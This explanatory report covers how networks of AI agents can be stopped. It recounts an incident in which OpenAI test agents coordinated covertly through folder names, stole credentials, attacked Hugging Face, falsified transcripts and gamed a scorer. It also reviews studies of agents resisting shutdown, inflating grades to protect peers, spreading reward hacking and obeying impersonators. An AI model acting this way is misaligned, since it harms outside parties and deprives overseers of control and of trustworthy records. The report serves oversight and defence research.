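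*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) gives a more favourable picture. It analyses over 4 million posts and finds many of the statistical patterns of human communities. For instance, activity is very unevenly spread, and interest in a post fades over time. But these patterns don't require the agents to understand one another, since a feed that shows new and popular posts first could produce much the same result.

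Neither the study that found warnings nor the one that found empty conversation can show what agents did after reading a post. Manik and Wang acknowledge that they don't know whether any agent carried out an instruction. An agent might have run a command after calling it unsafe, or without replying at all. Zerhoudi and colleagues came closest to recording actions. They found 3,529 Ethereum addresses on Moltbook with a history of transactions, but an address doesn't show whether an agent or its owner made the payments. Records on the owners' computers, or controlled tests on OpenClaw agents, would show what agents do after reading a post.

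### Who could have stopped what

Several parties could have intervened in Moltbook, and its operators did so more than once, though 404 Media noted that some AI enthusiasts regarded it as an uncontrolled experiment.

| Who | What they could stop | What would continue |
|---|---|---|
| Moltbook, later Meta | All posting and reading on the site, or any agent's account there | The agents, with all their other tools |
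| X | Verification of new owners through its accounts | Agents already on Moltbook |
| ClawHub | New downloads of a skill | Copies that owners had already installed |
| Model provider | Answers to agents that use its models | Agents on other providers' models or on open-weight models |
| Host | Agents on its rented servers | Agents on owners' own computers |
| Each owner | That owner's agent, completely | Everyone else's agents |

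Moltbook could therefore be shut down, but there was no single way to shut down all the agents that used it. Closing the site would probably have ended most contact between them. OpenClaw agents could in principle have continued over Telegram or another messaging service, but few had a regular partner to contact. They mostly responded to whatever the feed showed them, which makes Moltbook similar to the single directory that agents consult for every exchange. Agents that did business together would have more reason to save each other's addresses.

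Model providers might have been able to stop many of the agents themselves, but there is little evidence of how many agents used each model. Only 1.5% of agents, or about 1,600, named a model in their profiles, and 89% of those named Anthropic's Claude. These agents may not have been typical, but if they were, Anthropic could have cut off most of the network, at least until the owners switched models.

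Providers could also have identified these agents more easily than the purchasing agents. On each visit to Moltbook, an agent had to send the model the site's checklist, so a provider could have searched requests for that text and refused those containing it, without cutting off its other customers.

A shutdown would have done little harm, since hardly anyone depended on what the agents posted. But it might not have lasted, because an owner could connect an agent to Moltbook by sending the agent one line of text, and could have connected it to a replacement site just as easily.

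## OpenAI's agents in July 2026: about 1,200 that organised themselves

In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found one another during a test in which each should have worked alone. On Moltbook, by contrast, owners had sent their agents to meet others. About 700 of OpenAI's agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI owned all the agents and ran their models and most of the computers they used, but the shutdown that ended the test did not begin until 22 days after the first security alert.

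On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report with a dated timeline, and METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the technical report. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to OpenAI's offices for six days. The three investigators had the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. They left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them, so their counts are estimates.

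### A message board made of folder names

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can hack. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a secret string, called the flag. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the test, some with enough compute to run for days. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

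Some of the tasks were probably impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An agent stuck on such a task looked for other ways to pass. One of the few things it could reach was Artifactory, a store of software packages that all the agents shared. Agents could create folders there and see the names of folders that others had created, which let them use it as a message board by writing each message as a folder name.

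On 8 July, a stuck agent used this method to ask for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and by the end of 13 July the board held over 70,000 messages and files. Agents got past OpenAI's and Hugging Face's safeguards by exploiting software flaws and using credentials left exposed online.

Most of the work on the board was meant to fool the program that scored the test. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But some had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and they concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about the scorer. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack and could have handed in their flags without it.

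### Which warnings led to a stop

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. The times in the table are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What happened next | What carried on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent use an earlier message board and saw agents reach the internet | No stop | Training and the messages |
| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning of the internal network | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop | The agents' activity |
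| 5–6 July | Artifactory had crashed, and staff found an unauthorised user account on it | OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it | Hacking tests, from 7 July |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Unknown | Many runs stopped at once | Other runs |
| 13 July | Hugging Face found intruders in its systems | It cut off their access | The agents, on OpenAI's computers |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory credentials | OpenAI began stopping the runs at 17:37 | Other work with the same models |
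| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face intrusion | It blocked the test and disabled 311 repositories used for messages | The research model, in places until 29 July |

The alert of 27 June was probably the best chance to prevent the attack. Staff found that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other computers. If they had stopped the run, OpenAI would have lost one set of test results. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice to let the run continue. Perhaps the agents' strange behaviour seemed like a sign that the hacking test was working as intended.

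On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had crashed Artifactory, staff dealt with the compromised server by closing the flaw, cancelling the credentials and rebuilding the server. The rebuild wiped the message board as a side effect. The leaders of the response did not know about the board or understand what the messages meant, although on-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier. Perez describes a mismatch between those who recognise a danger and those who can act on it, and in this case both groups worked for the same company.

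When Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, it did not know whose they were. It also asked Modal, a cloud company, to remove them from a customer's rented computer that they were using as a base. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. On 20 July OpenAI worked out its part in the attack, after finding Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the intrusion.

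The alert on 19 July came from an attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI might have taken longer to notice the agents' activity if they had attacked only other companies. In the 5 hours and 34 minutes before staff began stopping the runs, agents read 956 stored secrets, took over a server and created a new administrator account. Three minutes before the first stops, an agent finally solved the kind of task the test had set.

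Shutting down the research model took even longer. On 23 July, OpenAI's staff reported stopping all work involving the model's family, but they later found another version still in light use and shut it down on 29 July. A company may need time to find every copy of a model, even if it owns them all.

### The unexplained stop on 12 July

The cause of the largest known halt before OpenAI intervened is unknown. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at once. They came from two batches with different starting times, and METR saw no sign that they had expected to run out of budget together. METR therefore thinks that something outside the agents killed them, but it could not determine what, and it did not check how the individual runs ended. OpenAI's timeline has no entry for the stop. The cause may have been a crash or routine maintenance, in which case nobody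 chose to stop the agents.

Messages fell sharply, partly because of the stop and partly because the agents had found nothing useful at Hugging Face about the scorer. But later that day, the remaining agents took credentials from Hugging Face servers in four cloud regions, and early on 13 July they downloaded some of the company's private source code. The number of messages was therefore a poor guide to the harm the agents could still do.

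Hugging Face's lockout ended the agents' access but did not make them stop trying. One agent took an error message to mean the service was overloaded and decided to wait. Another considered creating a new token to replace one that no longer worked. A third told the board that its token was invalid and this line of work was dead.

### How leaderless the network was

No agent had formal authority over the others, but some gave far more orders than most. About ten hours after the main board began, its founder heard from a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The founder sent the newcomer its notes and let it take over the research. The newcomer planned in its reasoning to set up a way to delegate and "not own everything", and it later sent hundreds of assignments.

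METR estimates that this agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Its share fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% on 11 July. Its influence was wider, because agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it on. METR sampled 30 agents at random, and nine had received work that could be traced back to this agent. Because the sample was so small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a sixth to nearly a half.

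The leading role also moved between agents. When the attack on Hugging Face became the main project on 11 July, other agents coordinated it. The most prominent was JAN183411, which had run its own commands on Hugging Face's servers. JAN183411 stopped with the others on 12 July, and the next day a different agent was coordinating an attack on Artifactory.

METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the Hugging Face attack began. Over 90% took part, some perhaps only briefly. Agents often recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. A few refused, and some took destructive action to prevent the transfer of private data, but they did not stop the rest.

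The agents also developed conventions for interrupting one another. They used HOLD to ask others to wait, VETO to block a proposal and STOP to ask for an action to end. Another label marked the owner of a shared file or tool. These conventions worked well in some cases. In one, a team had placed a modified program in shared storage, and only one agent had permission to change it. The program disappeared and that agent did not respond. A teammate with a copy looked up how long others had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown and restored the program when nobody objected. The owner later came back and thanked the teammate.

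In other cases the conventions barely constrained the agents. One agent announced a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, but no agent sent one. Another complained that a peer had ignored its requests to pause. A third hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when a peer posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

Agents could not verify who had written a message on the board, so any agent could issue an order in another's name. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, agents began to sign important messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages that day. Until then, OpenAI's staff could in principle have posted a HOLD in a coordinator's name. Forging an order this way was impossible with the GameOver Zeus bots, which checked signatures from the start. A forged HOLD might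 have paused some of OpenAI's agents for a while, but the conventions existed mainly to keep agents from interfering with one another's work, and a later GO could have restarted them.

### Removing the coordinators, the channel or the runs

Removing the leading coordinator would probably have achieved little. On its busiest day, other agents sent about 80% of the assignments, and its notes were easy to pass on. The stop on 12 July was a rough test of removing all the main coordinators together, because it included all 11 that METR's analysis ranked as most important to the attack. The remaining agents continued the attack and found a new coordinator. The test was imperfect, since many ordinary members stopped at the same moment, but losing them too should have made the attack harder to continue.

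Closing the channel looks more promising, because the board resembled the single directory that agents consult for every exchange. OpenAI estimated that one part of Artifactory carried at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that passed through the store. However, OpenAI had already wiped the board once. The first runs in METR's data began at about 21:00 on 7 July, and by 16:01 the next day agents were posting messages in the rebuilt store. These were new runs with no memory of the old board. But OpenAI had trained the research model while an earlier board existed, and it found that agents had sometimes earned rewards in training after using improvised channels. The habit of using such channels was therefore probably part of the model, and wiping the messages could not remove it.

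The agents also used at least one other message board inside Artifactory, and exchanged some files through outside services and Hugging Face datasets. Removing Artifactory altogether would still have broken up most of the coordination and closed the agents' main route to the internet. OpenAI eventually did this after the July attack. Even then, an agent working alone on an impossible task would have had a reason to look for a way around the rules.

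Only stopping the runs halted the agents themselves, but their work remained available to later agents. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model in a separate test found key material and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI therefore needed to end the current runs, prevent new ones from starting and clean up what the agents had left behind. It began doing all three on 19 and 20 July.

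### Automated alerts and the Control Room

OpenAI already had software that checked models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) made such monitoring compulsory whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in tests or in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour. According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), by October the system had four automated layers, followed by human responders. In the first layer, detectors examine a model's internal activity, and in the later ones, AI models review and investigate what the detectors flag. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

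Under the new procedure, OpenAI also aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring detects worrying activity. The most serious alerts page safety, security and research staff at any hour. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This reverses the default of 27 June, when staff knew the activity was real and let it continue. Under the new rule, they would have had to pause it if the system had classed the alert as serious enough.

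Control Room, which OpenAI announced in November, carries out the stop. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it tracks every research job that requests output from a model and can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision. The monitoring system can mark a job as stopped by sending the job's identifier to Control Room. When the job next requests output, the model's server checks the identifier and rejects the request. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026) reports that the delay exists because servers briefly store earlier permissions, and that OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

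If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the servers refuse all the requests it governs. An agent therefore cannot escape a halt by disabling Control Room. But one fault could stop all of OpenAI's research on its most advanced models. A company can accept that risk for its own experiments, but customers might not for agents that run their businesses.

The 35 seconds are only about 1% of the total response time if staff use both half-hours in full. An hour may be too long, because on 19 July the agents created an administrator account 49 minutes after gaining full control of a server. OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers an alert, and eventually wants severe cases to trigger a fully autonomous shutdown. That would save time, but a false alarm could then stop useful work before anyone had checked the alert.

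OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI made the estimate after studying the incident, so it knew what to look for, and the next group of agents may behave differently.

Monitoring also depends on accurate records, and the agents had started to falsify theirs. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent had made it look as if it ran a different command or received a different result. These were small tests, and the agents' reasoning showed that they wanted to fool the automated scorer rather than people. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its monitors read, but METR found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. Both could be correct if the monitors used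 a separate log, but otherwise the monitoring is less reliable than OpenAI suggests.

Control Room also acts only on the model. In July, some agents left scripts that would send information to the board after the agents had finished. Another script, running on Hugging Face's servers, checked for new commands every five seconds. Blocking the model would have stopped agents from writing more commands, but it would not have stopped the scripts already running.

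The delay in stopping the agents disrupted OpenAI's research. After the attack, OpenAI suspended much of its research that let advanced models run code or use the internet, and for two weeks it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. In mid-August, a significant number of jobs involving Astra, its next model, were still waiting for more secure systems.

### One owner for every agent

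This should have been an easy network to halt. The agents had no leader, but OpenAI owned them all, provided their model, and controlled the servers and the message channel. It could also read the agents' reasoning, which gave it better evidence than an outside regulator would normally get. It needed no court order, and no other firm depended on the agents' work. The research model wasn't on sale, so shutting it down cut off no customers.

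One difficulty was that the agents were unusually good at hacking, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure that ability. Most agents doing ordinary work, such as buying cardboard, would not break into a server to keep talking to one another. But the agents' skill had little to do with the early delays, because by 27 June OpenAI had detected the activity and traced it to the test, and had the means to stop it.

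A provider could build something like Control Room for its customers' agents, and OpenAI has separate shutdown tools for its public services. But no label would identify the purchasing agents that had joined the boycott, whereas in July OpenAI could stop everything labelled ExploitGym.

Even in July, OpenAI could control only its own systems. It could stop the agents, but Hugging Face had to replace its stolen credentials and remove the agents' access, and Modal had to deal with the rented computer. The two companies began this work a week before OpenAI realised that the agents were its own.

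## Experiments on whether agents obey, ignore or pass on a stop

OpenAI's Control Room can halt an agent without its cooperation by blocking the model's output. Nobody has that power over agents that run on many companies' models. An easier option is to message the agents to stop, but this works only if they comply. In experiments, most agents complied, but some carried on, and some also stopped for people who had no right to stop them.

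### A stranger with the owner's name

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six OpenClaw agents, each with its own virtual machine and email account and access to the chat service Discord. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave.

One agent, Ash, refused a researcher's requests for private information and referred the researcher to its owner, Chris. The researcher changed their display name to Chris and tried again. Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID was the same and refused. But when the researcher opened a new private channel, where Ash could not see the earlier conversation, it accepted the name as proof of identity. It deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and let the impostor reassign administrative access. According to the case summary, Ash also complied with an order to shut down, although a screenshot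 caption describes it only as starting to prepare a shutdown.

A stop that anyone can trigger is dangerous. Perez makes this point about escalators, where a passer-by who presses the stop button for no reason can injure riders. If the purchasing agents obeyed anyone who used their owner's name, a competitor could halt a firm's supplies with one message.

Agents can also pass on false stops. Another researcher persuaded Ash to adopt a set of rules kept in an online document that the researcher could still edit. The researcher then added a "Security Test Day", on which Ash was supposed to get other agents to shut down. Ash sent a manipulative email to an agent called Flux to try to make it stop.

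Agents can also be too suspicious. A researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their real owner and warning that an impostor had taken over his accounts. Both correctly rejected the claim, but they checked it by asking the Discord account that had supposedly been stolen. If the story had been true, the thief would have reassured them, and the real owner could not have stopped them with a message.

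An agent's promise to stop is also unreliable. During an argument, Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, then answered the next person who wrote. It had no way to block messages or halt its own program.

The study was exploratory and gives no failure rates. Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. But an attacker can keep trying, and the agent in the new channel had no memory of the earlier attempts.

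### What a signature check adds

Authentication means checking that a command comes from someone entitled to give it. If owners digitally signed their stop commands, as the GameOver Zeus botmasters signed their commands, a stranger who copied an owner's display name could not forge a stop command.

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested how agents respond to a request to stop when such a check is available. They cut off recordings of agents doing software work partway through and inserted the request. The agent could stop, postpone, refuse or ask for a signature check. They tested seven models on 50 tasks from each of three collections, with six wordings of the request at ten points in each task, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models ignored 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of the stops in the three collections.

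In a smaller set of tests, the stop request arrived as plain text, with no trusted operator and no way to check it. The researchers also planted unsigned stop requests in files and database results that the agents read while working. The correct response in these tests was to carry on. The table gives the results for one collection, Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Ignored a stop, signature check available | Ignored a stop, no check available | Obeyed a planted stop, no check available |
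|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When models couldn't check whether a stop was real, those that obeyed real stops most reliably also tended to obey planted ones. Training a model to be more obedient would probably make this worse. Authentication could help, since Fable 5 was wary of unsigned requests but ignored no stops when it could check them.

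The signature may not explain all of the improvement, because the instructions in the main tests also named a trusted operator and gave the agent an explicit way to stop, and agents could stop without checking anything. The planted requests came without a check, so the last column doesn't show how many forgeries a check would catch.

Agents sometimes ignore a stop even when its signature is valid. In the collection of real developers' sessions, 60.8% of the responses that ignored a stop came after the software had confirmed the signature. Kimi K3, for example, verified a scheduled shutdown but asked to postpone it because it had not yet submitted a repair it had finished. It also received a warning that its computing budget was nearly used up, with an instruction to stop immediately, and treated it as a reason to work faster.

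In the tests without a check, the agent carried on with its task without stating a refusal in 77% of non-compliant responses, so whoever sends a stop needs to watch what the agents do next. Agents were least likely to ignore a stop worded to say that the team had cancelled the task, perhaps because it left them nothing to finish.

These tests covered one agent at a time, only on software tasks, and recorded its response to a single request. They did not shut down any running process, and they could not detect an agent that would try to prevent its owner from sending the request.

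### Whether agents resist being shut down

In the best-known experiment on resistance, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues found that some leading models interfered with a shutdown to finish a set of mathematics problems. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that this is weak evidence of a general tendency to resist. The models had been told to complete a task, they had no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt it, and nothing harmful depended on whether they stopped.

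Clearly telling the models to comply also reduced resistance, to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, although it remained at 72% in Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. It also disappeared when they told the models that the shutdown was meant to replace them with a more capable system. If the models had been trying to preserve themselves, that explanation should have made them resist more.

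*The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 agents in realistic workplace scenarios in which nobody asked for anything harmful. In scenarios built around a threat of shutdown or new restrictions, the agents took a harmful action, such as deceiving someone or leaking private data, 15.8% of the time. The study did not measure how often agents refused to stop, so this much lower figure can't show that resistance is rarer in realistic settings. The results suggest that the threat of shutdown is not an especially strong cause of bad behaviour, since the rate was 20.9% across all scenarios and 26.0% where the agent could save effort by taking a shortcut.

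### Asking one agent to shut down another

A company might use one AI agent to decide whether another should keep running. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested eight models in situations like this. In one, a model graded another agent's work, knowing that a low grade would lead to the agent's shutdown. All eight models sometimes protected the other agent without being asked to, for example by inflating its grade or interfering with the shutdown. They did so more often for agents that had cooperated with them before. The highest rate recorded was 99%.

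A replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, tested five of the models and found the same pattern in most scenarios. The size of the effect was less stable, and the results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. The replication also replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low grade. Four models protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI.

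That makes loyalty among AI systems an unlikely explanation. The models may just be lenient when a bad grade has serious consequences for someone. Whatever the cause, a lenient reviewer is a problem for a company that wants to stop an agent. OpenAI's monitoring relies partly on AI models to review other models' behaviour. Such a reviewer should probably have no history of working with the agents it judges, and conventional software should carry out the stop.

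### How cheating spreads, and whether a stop would

Stopping a few agents early might be enough if harmful behaviour spreads from them to the rest. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how cheating spreads. Agents received programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code failed it. The instructions told them to report the faulty test and forbade writing code just to pass it. Agents that wrote such code anyway counted as cheating.

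Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, all running on one OpenAI model. Each agent could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent always cheated, 64 planted agents were always honest, and the other 191 were free to do either. On one problem, the share of free agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

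Most of the agents' cheating neighbours were not assigned at random, so the comparison alone doesn't prove the agents copied them. Vaid's smaller experiments are better evidence because they controlled what each agent saw. Adding one successful cheat to the record of teammates' work raised cheating from 9% to 86% among agents running on GPT-4.1.

These results favour acting early, but isolating the first cheater would not have been enough. In a network with 191 free agents, about 21 (11%) cheated. At most six of them could see the planted cheater's code, so at least 15 must have started cheating without copying it. Seeing others fail may have been the cause. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, whereas none did when they saw no earlier work. Isolation can slow copying, but agents may keep finding the same shortcut until someone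 fixes the test. OpenAI's agents in July also had a reason to look for ways around the rules, because they had impossible tasks.

An isolated agent can also influence others through the work it leaves behind. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat but left the rejected cheats in the shared record, 34% of the agents that saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats would stop the spread, but did not run that test.

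Restarting agents looks more promising. Of the agents that had seen a successful cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen a successful cheat and 32% if the first agent had seen an empty record. So clearing an agent's memory before letting it resume may remove much of what it picked up from others, though it would not remove a habit learned in training.

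None of these studies tested whether a stop spreads as readily as cheating does, and the closest evidence is about warnings. When the planted honest agents warned their neighbours about the faulty test, cheating after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%. The planted agents posted the warnings themselves, so the result shows that other agents heeded them, not whether they passed them on. In a small-team experiment, adding an honest agent's note that it had abandoned the task barely changed how many agents cheated (78 of 84 with the note and 81 of 84 without it).

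In another experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record showed that the cheat had been accepted. A stop might also work less well if it comes after agents have seen the forbidden behaviour succeed. Agents also have less reason to copy a stop than a cheat, because a cheat helps them finish their task and a stop prevents them from finishing it. OpenAI's agents invented STOP messages in July, but used them mostly to coordinate work that they were trying to continue.

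Cheating also depended heavily on the model and the problem. When Claude Opus 5.5 could see a successful cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. No agent cheated on the second problem in the network experiment. The purchasing agents run on several providers' models, so behaviour might spread less evenly among them than in Vaid's networks.

### Stopping a web agent from outside

A website's operator can change what a visiting agent reads, but cannot sign a stop order for the agent or cut off its model. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2025) tested whether text on a web page could halt an agent already carrying out a harmful task. Their benchmark, KILLBENCH, contains 550 harmful requests, such as collecting people's personal details. They placed one of four kinds of text on the second page the agent visited.

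The main measure leaves out agents that refused the task before seeing the text. It is

share halted on reading the text ÷ (1 − share that had already refused).

If 20 agents out of 100 refuse at the start and 40 more halt on reading the text, the rate is 40/80, or 50%.

Text that the researchers had refined by automated trial and error halted 47.1% of agents on average. A handwritten instruction to stop halted 46.3%, and a legal warning 22.6%. Text optimised against a different model from the one the agent ran on almost never worked. The average across all four kinds of text was 46.2% for agents running on GPT-5.2 but only 8.9% for those on Gemma 4. The text also worked less well when the operator had told the agent to ignore such messages. With that instruction, the refined text halted 31% of Grok 4.3 agents, down from 71%.

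The texts that halted harmful agents most effectively also interfered most with legitimate ones. Agents running on GPT-5.2 normally completed 78.7% of a set of harmless tasks, but they completed 22.0% with the refined text on the page and 0.8% with the handwritten instruction. The refined text halted about half of the harmful agents on the same model, so harmless task completion fell by 1.13 percentage points for each percentage point of harmful agents halted.

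Lee and colleagues made sure that every agent that had not already refused saw the text, but a real agent might skip the page or never load that part of it. They also ran each test only once and tested only web agents. In the cardboard supplier's case, the boycotting agents might not visit its website at all, so the text would mainly stop customers that were still buying.

This method also conflicts with authentication, because website text that tells an agent to stop is an unsigned request from a stranger, much like the requests that Biyani and colleagues planted in files. An agent that learned to reject forged stops would probably ignore the website's text too. Lee and colleagues regard the text as a stopgap until websites and agents have an authenticated way to exchange rules.

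### A stop sent to many owners' agents

A network could stay connected if 17% of its agents ignore a stop but break apart if only 3.6% do. The lower figure is the overall rate on Terminal-Bench 2 when agents could check the signature, and the higher is roughly the average when they could not. The 10,000 purchasing agents have ten links each on average. If 3.6% of them ignore a stop, the 360 that remain have an average of only 0.36 links each, too few to hold the network together. If 17% ignore it, 1,700 remain with an average of 1.7 links each, and the fragmentation model implies that about 1,200 of them still form one connected group.

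This calculation assumes that the agents that ignore the stop are scattered at random. But agents that run the same model may react alike, and if they also deal mainly with one another, a connected group could keep running even when most of the network obeys. The rates also come from software agents tested alone, and purchasing agents might behave differently.

None of these experiments sent a stop to a large network of agents with different owners. Vaid's networks were large, but one researcher ran them on one model, while Shapira and colleagues studied only six agents, with more than one owner. A realistic test would need hundreds or thousands of agents on several models, including some whose owners had told them to keep going. It would measure how long the last agent took to stop, how many restarted, whether agents relayed the message, and what happened to unfinished payments and orders.

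Such a test would also have to specify whose signature counts. An owner's signature should stop only that owner's agent. For one message to stop all the agents, every owner would have to tell its agent in advance to trust the same key, and anyone who stole that key could halt every firm's purchasing at once.

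## Agent identification and credentials that can be revoked

An owner's signed message stops an agent only if the agent obeys it. Revocation, which means cancelling a credential before it expires, works even if the agent disobeys, because the bank or web shop refuses the agent's next request. But to halt a network this way, someone must know which agents belong to it, what credentials they hold and who can cancel them. When the agents have thousands of owners, no single party has that information. Researchers and standards bodies have proposed identifiers and permissions that would supply it.

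### What an agent ID would contain

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance, or running copy, of an AI system. Each instance needs its own ID because two copies of one model can behave very differently, for example if an attacker has hijacked one. The ID would lead to information such as the system's documentation, past incidents, the company running it and any other agents it has created. The paper compares this to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one particular Boeing 747 and leads to its maintenance history.

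In one of Chan and colleagues' scenarios, an agent starts to spam discussion forums while its user isn't watching. Each forum has the agent's ID, so it can block the agent and report the ID to the company that runs the agent. That company gets several complaints about the same ID, investigates and may shut the agent down. Without an ID, each forum could only cancel its own access token, and the agent could move on to new forums. The scheme depends on the company acting on complaints, and Chan and colleagues admit it might not.

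IDs would also help model providers identify the agents in the cardboard boycott. If every request carried an ID, a regulator could send each provider a list of agents to cut off, and everyone else could keep using the model. The regulator would still need evidence that those agents had colluded, since an ID shows only who sent an email.

The name of an agent's owner need not be public. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares the link between an agent and a responsible person or company to a car's licence plate. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and disclose it for a good reason, as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

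IDs are of little use if people can fake them. An attacker might alter an ID in transit, invent one, or attach a genuine ID to the wrong agent. Encrypted connections and digital signatures protect against alteration and invention, but preventing reuse requires tying the ID to everything the agent sends. An agent's behaviour can't replace an ID, because the same prompt can lead to quite different actions, as *AI Identity* (2026) points out.

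### A separate entrance for agents

Chan and colleagues (2025) propose that a service could give agents their own channel, such as a dedicated interface or a reserved block of internet addresses. If harmful instructions spread from agent to agent like a computer worm, the service could close that channel while people kept using the ordinary one. This would avoid a major drawback of halting a market or a blockchain, which is that it stops everybody.

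Email is the channel that matters in the purchasing network. If email companies carried agents' messages separately from people's, they could break up the boycott by shutting off the agents' email, without finding out which agents were involved. Their human customers would notice nothing, but every innocent agent would lose its email too. The paper leaves open whether separating agents' traffic is possible or desirable for a service like email.

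Agents also have to use the channel. A service could encourage this by making it faster than the channel for people, and by limiting how quickly anyone can act through the human one. The paper warned in January 2025 that there might not be much time, because agents then struggled with websites designed for people but would probably improve. OpenClaw agents can now operate an ordinary web browser, so if a service closed the agent channel, some might return through the human one, though the speed limit would at least slow them down.

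### Giving an agent a permission instead of a password

An agent's access is hard to revoke when the agent uses its owner's credentials. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that people commonly give agents their own passwords. The service may then be unable to tell the agent from the owner, and it can't lock out one without the other.

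The OAuth 2.0 standard lets someone connect an app to, for example, an online calendar without giving the app their password. The calendar service issues the app a token for a limited purpose and can later cancel it without affecting the password. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) builds on OAuth and a related login standard, OpenID Connect, so that users can delegate authority to an agent that has its own identity.

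The agent may in turn give another agent a task and some of its own permissions. Under *Agent Authenticator*, a proposal from November 2026, the new permission can't cover any service or action that the original doesn't, and it can't expire later. An agent that may buy cardboard until Friday can't authorise another to buy pallets, or to buy cardboard on Saturday.

### Halting an agent by revocation, step by step

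Suppose one of the firms wants to stop its purchasing agent by cancelling the agent's credentials.

1. The firm's identity provider, the system that manages its logins, has already issued the agent a token for each service it uses, such as email, a supplier's ordering system and the bank.
2. Each time the agent makes a request, the service checks the token. Under *Agent Authenticator*, it confirms among other things that nobody has revoked the credential, that the signature is valid and that the permission covers this action.
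3. Someone decides to cancel. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists possible reasons, including a leaked credential, abnormal activity and a change to the agent's model or instructions.
4. The identity provider cancels the tokens, and the news has to reach every service that accepts them.
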